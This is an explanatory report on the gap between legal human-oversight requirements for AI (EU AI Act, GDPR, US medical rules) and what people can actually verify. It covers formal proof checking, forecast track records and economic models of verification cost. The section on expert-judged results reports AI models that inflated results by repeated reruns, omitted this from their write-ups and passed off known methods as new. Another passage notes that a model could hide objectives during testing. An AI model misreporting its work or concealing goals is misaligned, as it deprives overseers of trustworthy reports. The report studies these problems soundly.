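# Governing AI systems that people cannot fully oversee or verify

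## What is the gap between what regulation requires and what people can check?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system in use, judges its behaviour and can override or stop it. Lawmakers rely on it heavily. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires it for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists as needing special safeguards, such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Many companies also promise in their own policies that a person will look at the output before it reaches a customer.

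All of these rules depend on a person who can tell when the system is wrong. Any bookkeeper can do this for a tool that sorts invoices. But when people buy a system because it does something its designers and users cannot, it is unclear who is qualified to correct it.

EU law divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. If a software firm sells a program for ranking job applicants and a bank uses it to hire, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank's staff oversee the program day to day, although the firm understands it better. Verification is narrower than oversight. It means establishing by evidence that an output is correct or that a claim about a system is true. For example, a biopsy can verify one diagnosis, and a trial can verify that a scanner misses few tumours.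 An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions, with little or no human approval of each one. Whoever oversees an agent therefore has to judge a long series of actions instead of the single answer a simpler tool would give.

### Why the law wants a human judge

In a 2023 article, the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price listed the roles that a "human in the loop" can play, and *Beyond the Iudex Threshold* (Albert and Brown, 2024) takes up that list. The obvious role is to catch plain mistakes, bias, and situations that the designers did not foresee. Another is to protect people's dignity, above all when a decision goes against them. A third is to be someone whom a court or an injured patient can hold responsible when harm follows.

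Of these, only error correction strictly requires that the person can judge the output. An official can hear a complaint respectfully without being able to recompute a risk score, though the hearing is worth little if the official cannot tell whether the score is wrong. The case for accountability is weaker. Crootof and her co-authors warned that the human in the loop may have too little control to deserve the blame, and may shield the people who designed, bought or deployed the system. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin gives an example in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company reached a civil settlement, while the safety driver faced a charge of negligent homicide. Albert and Brown would instead have the overseer supply the conscience a machine lacks, by keeping its decisions within the law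 and social norms.

### The argument that oversight fails where it matters most

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to take it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the role therefore typically goes to experts in the field where the system works. The AI Act's oversight article likewise calls for a person with real power to override the output, a point that *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses.

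Oversight is weakest where an AI system is most valuable. People want the most valuable systems because those systems judge some matter better than people do, so an overseer who cannot judge it equally well provides only nominal oversight. If the overseer could, the system would do little more than save labour.

Htin criticises statutes for requiring human oversight without ensuring that people are able to provide it. Htin's example is a hospital tool that detects tumours from correlations between pixels that humans cannot see. American courts often decide negligence by the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is at fault if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If the precaution is for a clinician to look for a pattern that no human can see, B has no upper limit and the inequality never holds, so the formula is either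 useless in such a case or finds no one negligent.

Price (2017) made an earlier, medical version of the argument in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, which studied algorithms that machine learning derives from large sets of health data and whose inner rules nobody can state. Price compares them to recognising a duck in a photograph, which people do at once without being able to write down how. Price argues that these algorithms are most valuable where the biology is too complex to spell out, such as the joint effect of thousands of genes. In those cases, the usual ways of judging a treatment fail. Doctors and regulators typically know a good deal about how a drug works, whereas the developers of a black-box algorithm may know only that something "reproducibly works, but not how or why". A clinical trial could show whether an algorithm works without explaining how, but many of these algorithms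 will never go through one, partly because they tailor advice to very specific groups of patients.

Price did not conclude that hospitals should reject black-box algorithms. Radiologists also misread images, at a persistent rate that Price puts at around 30%, so rejecting an algorithm because nobody can explain it can also harm patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Black-box software cannot meet that condition, so Price reads the Act as leaving it under the FDA's authority.

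Albert and Brown, a corporate privacy officer and a deputy attorney general of Nevada, raise the same concern outside medicine. They define the "Iudex Threshold" as the point at which a machine makes judgments that go beyond its initial programming and that its creators did not intend. Human oversight, they write, is "sustainable only where the AI acts in ways anticipated by its creators". Past the threshold, regulators lose the benefit of a machine that learns if they constrain it too much, and allow harms that nobody foresaw if they constrain it too little. At one extreme, they describe a shopping site's chatbot whose preprogrammed replies will never abuse a customer but may not answer the customer's question. At the other is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from its conversations and took down after users taught it racist and sexist insults.

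The threshold is a loose concept. Albert and Brown write of machines that rewrite their own code as they learn, while Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe today's large models as fixed at training time. But a model can surprise people without changing after its release. Albert and Brown's best example is the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, at the board game Go. One commentator took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake, and Lee needed nearly fifteen minutes to reply.

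Biotechnologists have reached a similar point. In the editorial *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) accept that complete oversight may no longer be viable in certain contexts, but argue that well-chosen interventions can still preserve accountability and safety. Although this is an editorial judgment, it concedes part of what "the human stays in control" appears to promise and raises the question of which interventions still work.

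### Where the argument fails

Judging an answer often takes less ability than producing it, though the argument assumes that both take the same ability. The commentators could not assess AlphaGo's move, but anyone who knew the rules could see who won. Someone with a pocket calculator can confirm the factors of a number that a computer took days to factor. Catalini and colleagues say this explains why the first AI products to spread widely made chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds.

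Sometimes this kind of check catches false alarms but not misses. If Htin's imaging tool flags a tumour, a biopsy can confirm or refute the finding, whether or not the clinician can see it in the image. But nobody orders biopsies for patients the tool clears, so the tumours it misses are discovered late or never.

A hospital that cannot judge a single recommendation may still be able to measure how often the recommendations are right. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer monitoring a system's accuracy over many cases. A person can be bad at one and good at the other. In *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine* (2017), Price accepts that doctors and hospitals are poorly placed to judge a black-box algorithm's accuracy, but argues that they can and should check the developer's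 expertise and whether outsiders have validated the product. A year later Price proposed a fuller scheme, summarised in Medical Xpress' *Law professor suggests a way to validate and integrate deep learning* (2018). It combines sound development procedures and training data, verification on independent test data, and performance standards that hold up against real-world evidence.

Counting works when there are many similar cases, when someone eventually learns the right answer, and when conditions stay much the same. It also suits some claims better than others. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) say in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's outputs are often adequate for narrow, measurable properties such as demographic bias. They say such tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective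 during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

People can also limit what a system does without judging each of its answers. A doctor who could not reproduce an algorithm's insulin dose can still set a maximum dose. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, recommends similar guardrails that halt a system or modify its actions in conditions it cannot handle. It does so because many systems are bad at recognising their own limits. Albert and Brown also want regulation to set the outer boundaries of what is allowed and leave individual judgments alone. But a wrong dose below the maximum still reaches the patient. A maximum low enough to exclude every harmful dose would also exclude much of the treatment, which is the same dilemma Albert and Brown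 raise.

The argument therefore covers some systems, though fewer than it first seems to. Suppose a system recommends a combination of cancer drugs for a patient with a rare genetic profile. No oncologist can derive the recommendation, too few similar patients exist for a trial, and every drug in the combination is permitted. If the patient dies, nobody will know whether another combination would have worked. Price thought black-box algorithms were most valuable in medicine similar to this.

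### Four causes that need different remedies

People check AI systems less than rules require partly because they lack the ability to do more. Overseers may also lack time, checkers may lack access, and the law may not cover a particular use. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

Htin's clinician is asked to confirm something human eyes cannot see. Other overseers are able to check the AI system's work at first but lose the skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes how people become skilled at a task through practice, which they no longer get when an AI system does the task for them. A lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may stop noticing when a clause is missing. Regular practice without the system can slow that loss, but it won't help the clinician see more, so the clinician needs another kind of evidence or a narrower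 use of the tool.

Even competent people cannot check an AI system's work when it produces too much too quickly. A programmer who can review one page of an agent's code cannot review ten thousand pages in a few days. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify the measurability gap. In their economic model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, a firm can still profit from unverified output because others bear part of the harm. This result is theoretical, and the size of the gap in any given trade has to be measured. Adding reviewers, checking a sample of the output, or slowing the pace of work can narrow it.

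In 2020, Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but, according to the EDPS, faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. The obstacle was access, since its statisticians already had the skills to judge a statistical model. Price found similar barriers in hospitals, where developers keep their validation methods secret and contracts can stop doctors from sharing what they have seen of an algorithm's performance. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the model access that a rule's evidence requires and the access that independent checkers have. In none of the seven governance instruments they examined most closely could outside checkers verify every kind of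 claim with their current access, a problem that a right to inspect would remedy.

Finally, a system may be easy to check and still fall outside the rules. The Cures Act excludes software for maintaining wellness from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA cannot use its device powers to demand evidence about such an app, even if testing it would be simple. The GDPR's right to challenge an automated decision helps an applicant whom a bank's algorithm refuses credit but, as Albert and Brown observe, not a pedestrian whom a self-driving car hits. Only legislators can close these gaps, and they do not always try. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted court procedure to the difficulty of proving harm by AI, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* finds no proposed successor.

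## Which AI results can people check when they could not have produced them?

A mathematician may be able to confirm a proof they could never have found, and a coastal town learns by Friday whether Monday's storm forecast was right. AI results fall into four kinds, depending on how they can be checked. A computer can check some, and later events show whether others were right. Some need the judgment of experts, who are few and slow. The rest can be checked only after the decision that depended on them, or never. A single system can produce all four kinds, so this classification applies to individual results rather than to AI products.

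### Results that a computer can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that reported progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

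OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the model the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Human referees cannot read at that pace, but about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean.

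To use Lean, someone writes the theorem as an exact formal statement and the proof as a series of steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows logically from axioms, definitions and earlier results. One wrong sign is enough to make the check fail. The kernel is small enough for experts to scrutinise closely, and other programs can check the same proof independently, as Lean's chief architect explains in a talk (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). Independent checks are useful because Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through. Barring such a bug, it makes no difference whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the proof.

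The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A formal statement that is accidentally too weak does more damage, because the computer will accept a valid proof of it even though people wanted to prove something else.

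In the OpenAI release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, and its Lean code proves a corollary from the paper instead of the main result. A reader who heard only that the paper "came with a Lean proof" would wrongly think the computer had checked the main result.

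Comparing the two statements takes a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean. This is usually easy, but a recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions to state. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Large proofs can also require powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

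Still, reading 5,600 lines of definitions is far less work than refereeing a proof that fills hundreds of thousands of lines. Writing the formal version also takes less work than it used to. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) describes how AI now lets researchers verify their own papers, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten results at roughly $2,000, and the model that found them then wrote a Lean certificate for each. The certificates are no less reliable because the same model wrote the proofs, since Lean's kernel applies the same test to all code.

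Outside mathematics, people can rarely write down exactly what they want. A programmer can define what it means for a list to be in order and prove that a program sorts it, but nobody has a formal definition of a fair hiring decision.

### Results that later events settle

Meteorologists can grade a hurricane model without knowing how it reached its forecasts. They measure the distance between where the model predicted the storm's centre would be, a set number of hours ahead, and where it actually was, then average the errors over many forecasts.

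Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported in September that Google DeepMind's model had so far that season predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than every other publicly available model (*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, 2026). It had also beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts. Lowry used data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. In its own announcement, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), Google DeepMind puts the benefit at an extra day of warning.

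In early October, Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida Panhandle near Destin. Conventional models first predicted it would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the Panhandle from the start (Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm is weak evidence, since a bad model can also be right by chance, so people should judge the model by its average accuracy over the season.

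Hurricane forecasts are unusually easy to check because the storm arrives within days and the forecast does not affect its path. But many AI decisions affect what people later see. If an imaging tool misses a tumour, doctors may not learn it was there, and a bank that refuses a loan on an AI system's advice never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

A track record also can't confirm the current forecast before people have to act on it. A mayor who has to order an evacuation knows how the model did on past storms and must hope that this one is similar. People at the National Hurricane Center still decide what to issue (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Their official tracks have been less accurate on average than the model's, so there has to be another reason to keep them in charge. For example, they might notice a failure unlike any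 in the record or judge better how to word a warning.

### Results that only a few experts can judge

Much AI research aims to raise a score, so a computer might be able to grade it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of this idea. Epoch asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a method people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper.

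On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared equal training times and counted only the gain achieved within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

The models' own write-ups made their results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models also presented methods as new when they did little or others had already published them. Any computer could calculate the score, but researchers had to go through each result by hand to find out how much the score meant.

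The problem was harder to notice with newer models. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO, but did not mention its source. A reader who did not know SDPO could easily have mistaken the method for a new discovery.

Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and many co-authors gave an AI agent research questions that had no score to improve (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the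 original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

Graders gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, which included reviewing the literature, fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, but they showed poor judgment. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

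Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents reported honestly on their weak research, but it still took specialists to see how weak it was. Each review took days of work by someone who had already spent months on the same question, which is why the study covers only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI system had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach.

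Ordinary peer review takes less effort but is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. AI reviewers might reduce the effort further. The ones the agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but both papers were bad, so the study cannot show whether those reviewers recognise good work.

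These models are no longer the newest, but the findings still partly hold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial from November in which Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its capability index, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees.

In both research experiments, the graders already knew a good human answer to the question, so they could see that the AI's answer was worse. If an agent one day produces a result better than anything its graders could have, they will have no such answer to compare it with, and the review will probably take longer than a few days.

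### Results that nobody can check in time

Suppose an AI system draws up a thirty-year plan for a country's electricity grid. People will not know whether the plan was good until long after they have built the power stations, and even then they will not see how the alternatives would have turned out. They can test the early steps, such as a forecast of demand in the first year. A wrong forecast would be a warning about the rest of the plan, but an accurate one would be only weak evidence that the plan will still work in year twenty.

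Catalini and colleagues worry that work in corporate strategy, economic policy and venture capital is "dangerously easy to fake", more than that it is hard for AI to do. An agent can produce persuasive arguments and good quarterly figures while the real risk stays hidden for years. They compare this to thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

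No number of harmless answers can prove that a model will never give usable help with a weapon, though a single case of such help would prove that the danger exists. Tests can only limit how large the risk is likely to be. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean tests support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand. A system used a million times a day could still fail up to a thousand times daily at that rate. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a million would take about three million tests, all resembling real use, and someone trying to cause harm will look for the cases the testers left out.

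The claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous is also getting harder to support. METR, which evaluates AI models, announced in November 2026 that models' AI research abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Once a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, the test no longer shows the limits of its abilities.

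### Why firms use results that nobody has checked

Whether people can check a result and whether they will pay to do so are separate matters. Catalini and colleagues built their economic model around the second. They treat the economy as a long list of tasks, each with two costs. The cost to automate a task is its complexity divided by computing power times accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify it is

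w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the outcome comes out, and S is the expert's stock of experience. For a programming error that a compiler catches, t is milliseconds. For an investment in a new company it is years. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned expert can often tell early how something will turn out. But if experts' wages rise faster than their skill, hiring better ones makes verification more expensive.

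The formula includes the expert's wage for the entire wait because someone is considered answerable until the outcome is known. This suits a venture capitalist better than a weather office, which doesn't pay anyone to wait out the five days before a storm lands. It also doesn't quite fit the NeurIPS graders, who spent days on hard reading rather than waiting.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage. People can afford to verify the task when verification costs less than a fixed budget, which represents the most anyone would pay for safety. These two conditions divide tasks into four regimes.

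| | Verification is affordable | Verification is unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A routine proof with Lean code belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone, and an AI-written corporate strategy belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone. Repairing a roof is artisan work, since machines can't yet do it cheaply but the next rain will show whether the roof still leaks. Advising a family on who should inherit the business is hard to automate and hard to verify.

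The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The gap can understate how many tasks firms could automate that nobody can afford to verify. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 60 are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to verify and 30 are both. The gap is only 10 tasks, but firms could automate 30 that nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk depends on the second number, not the gap. The two numbers are equal once computing power has grown so much that every task is cheap to automate.

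Firms have good commercial reasons to enter the Runaway Risk Zone, since they save on wages immediately and others bear part of the later losses. In the model, a firm keeps adding checks until the last one costs as much as the harm it prevents, but it counts only the harm it will pay for. A firm that pays for a tenth of the damage checks as if the damage were a tenth as large. Checking also produces tools and lessons that competitors can use for free. And if customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they won't pay extra for it, so a careful firm risks losing business to a careless one. The model therefore predicts that firms will hire expert verifiers mainly where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in health care, finance and defence. Stricter liability would lead more firms to hire them.

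Unverified work can be harmless. In the model, the harm is proportional to (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L, where L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share of it that is verified, and τ measures how closely the agents follow what people intended, from 0 to 1. If τ were 1, firms could skip every check without causing harm. But nobody knows τ for a given system, and it is hard to measure without verification.

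The prediction that the gap will keep widening rests on several assumptions. The most important is that computing power makes automation cheaper, while verification still depends on human time. Mathematics is an exception, since AI has made formal checking much cheaper. Catalini and colleagues can accommodate this because they count any check a machine can perform as execution, not verification. But this defines verification as the checking that machines cannot yet do, so it is less surprising that it stays expensive. Catalini and colleagues also assume that AI checkers share the blind spots of the systems they check, and that experts become scarcer as automation removes the junior work that trained them. Both assumptions are plausible, but they are inputs to the model, as are wages and the verification budget.

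The argument that firms check too little requires much weaker assumptions. It holds whenever checking reduces harm and the firm pays for only part of that harm, regardless of how the gap changes.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when

error rate × chance of detection × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to write control software for town water pumps. Two percent of the programs contain a serious error, and a check catches 70% of those. An error that gets through does $500,000 of damage, of which the firm pays $50,000 and the town pays the rest. Each check therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $500,000 = $7,000, but only $700 of that goes to the firm.

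If an engineer can run the program through a simulator for $100, the firm will do it. If no simulator is good enough and an expert needs a week to check the program, at a cost of $6,000, the firm will skip the check because it would save the firm only $700. Yet the check would leave the firm and the town together $1,000 better off. A better expert would not change the firm's decision, because catching every error would save it only $1,000 per program. At the original detection rate, the firm would start paying for checks only if more than about 17% of its programs had serious errors.

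A firm may run out of experts before it runs out of money. An expert who works 50 weeks a year can check 50 programs, so a firm that produces 1,000 a year would need 20 experts. It could instead have one expert check a sample of 50. Each check would cost and save the same as before, but the combined results would also help the firm estimate its error rate, which the formula treats as already known. The estimate would be rough because, at the rates assumed here, 50 checks would most likely find one error or none.

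People often don't know the error rate for claims that a danger is absent, or the chance that a check would detect an error, so they cannot calculate whether checking is worth the cost. A firm that treats these unknown numbers as zero will always conclude that checking is a waste of money.

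## What do current rules require of human overseers, and which systems do they leave out?

Lawmakers and regulators have taken three main approaches to AI systems that nobody can review. In the EU, a company may sell such a system for a high-risk use if it equips people to oversee the system. In US medicine, software whose advice doctors cannot review counts as a medical device, so the FDA can demand evidence that it works. US bank regulators have excluded AI agents and generative AI (which produces text, images or code) from their guidance on models.

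The EU's rules are the most detailed, but those on human oversight do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment passed that July postponed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### The abilities that Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the current text published by the European Commission, puts the main duty for oversight on the provider, which must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

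Article 14(4) lists what the deployer's overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
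- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

A recruiter who uses a program to rank job applicants might know that it handles career breaks badly, that people tend to agree with its rankings, and what a score of 72 means. The recruiter can also move an applicant up the list or switch the program off. But the recruiter could still approve every mistake the program makes, because they may be unable to tell when a particular ranking is wrong.

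Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no test that they must pass. The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading, in which a system fails if its overseers catch almost nothing. Regulators would then have to measure how well people oversee each system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Regulators could use a checklist to confirm that the recruiter has a stop button, but they would need an experiment to find out whether the recruiter would press it at the right time.

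The Act doesn't set a specific minimum level of accuracy for the system either. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that the technical standard on accuracy offers metrics and methods but doesn't specify how accurate a system must be before it can be sold. The paper also points out that accuracy means little when a task has no single correct answer, such as dividing scarce housing assistance between families.

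A single legal limit on error rates would not suit every system, because a rate that is acceptable in a program that sorts job applications could be disastrous in one that controls a power station. But without a number in the law, the provider largely decides what is good enough. Outside assessors check high-risk systems only in limited circumstances, so in most cases the provider also judges whether it has met its own standard.

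### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) requires people to verify the output itself for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing the faces of stadium visitors with photographs of banned fans. The stadium may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

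People can do this job, at least roughly, because they can compare two faces without knowing how the software did so. The benefit of a second person depends on how independent the two judgments are. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If the same strong resemblance misleads both, the figure could stay close to 10%. Requiring them to check "separately" rules out two people signing the same form after one look, but it doesn't prevent the same photograph from misleading both.

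The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the uses where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. Police still face a weaker limit when they use such a system on recorded footage. They may not rely solely on its output to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

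### What the deployer must do

*Article 26*, published by the European Commission, sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

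The Act does not define "necessary competence", and the meaning matters most for a system that outperforms everyone. If competence means being able to judge the output, no hospital could find an overseer for software that detects what doctors cannot. If it means knowing how to operate the software and recognise a malfunction, many people would qualify, but their oversight would protect patients less. The second reading is more likely, since the first would ban many of the products the Act is meant to regulate.

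Lawyers and engineers also disagree about how much a deployer has to do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must design oversight measures, but that deployers have no clear duty to implement them. In their view, Article 26 only requires deployers to monitor the system passively, suspend its use when a risk appears, and assign competent staff. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, lists implementing the measures among the deployer's tasks.

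The text gives some support to both. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording implies that the deployer will implement them, and a deployer that ignored them would probably also break its duty to follow the instructions. But vague instructions make that duty vague too. If a provider writes "a qualified person should review important outputs", the deployer must decide who is qualified and which outputs are important.

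Records matter when nobody can judge an output at the time. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. A tumour that the software missed may take years to appear, so the minimum could expire long before anyone knows there was a mistake to investigate. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European standards body CEN, would require longer storage where harm is irreversible, until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. Under the draft, the logs are meant to let an authority or provider confirm that the system was working as the approved version should. Such logs could show that the software was working as approved when it missed the tumour, but not whether the approved version was good enough.

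### The GDPR puts a person inside the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

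*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the human involvement required by the GDPR from the oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act. Lawyers widely read the GDPR as requiring a person without whom there would be no decision. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. The AI Act's overseer is more like a switch, because the system runs without the overseer, who can step in to change or stop it. A loan officer who has to approve each refusal is a gate. If the bank sends each refusal unless the officer vetoes it within ten minutes, the officer is a switch.

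A bank can therefore satisfy one law and break the other. If a clerk signs every refusal without understanding any of them, a person takes part in each decision, but nobody oversees the system effectively. If an excellent supervisor watches a thousand automatic refusals and corrects the ten worst, the bank has real oversight, but the other 990 decisions were still fully automated. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 address the clerk's case by requiring meaningful involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This again raises the question of what counts as competence when the software draws on more knowledge than the clerk has.

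A company also cannot always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The court looked at how much the score influenced the result, which is a better test of a person's role than whether they signed off. This test is hard to apply to a system that is usually right, because careful and careless lenders will both follow its advice most of the time.

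The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a separate reform of data law. In early 2026, a draft from the Council, where the member governments negotiate, dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the decision.

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules on high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. These include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

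Many older systems will remain exempt even after these dates. The rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of whether their design changes. A company could sell a hiring program to private employers in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The exception makes sense for a machine that would be expensive to rebuild, but it gives software providers a reason to put off major improvements, including ones that would make oversight easier.

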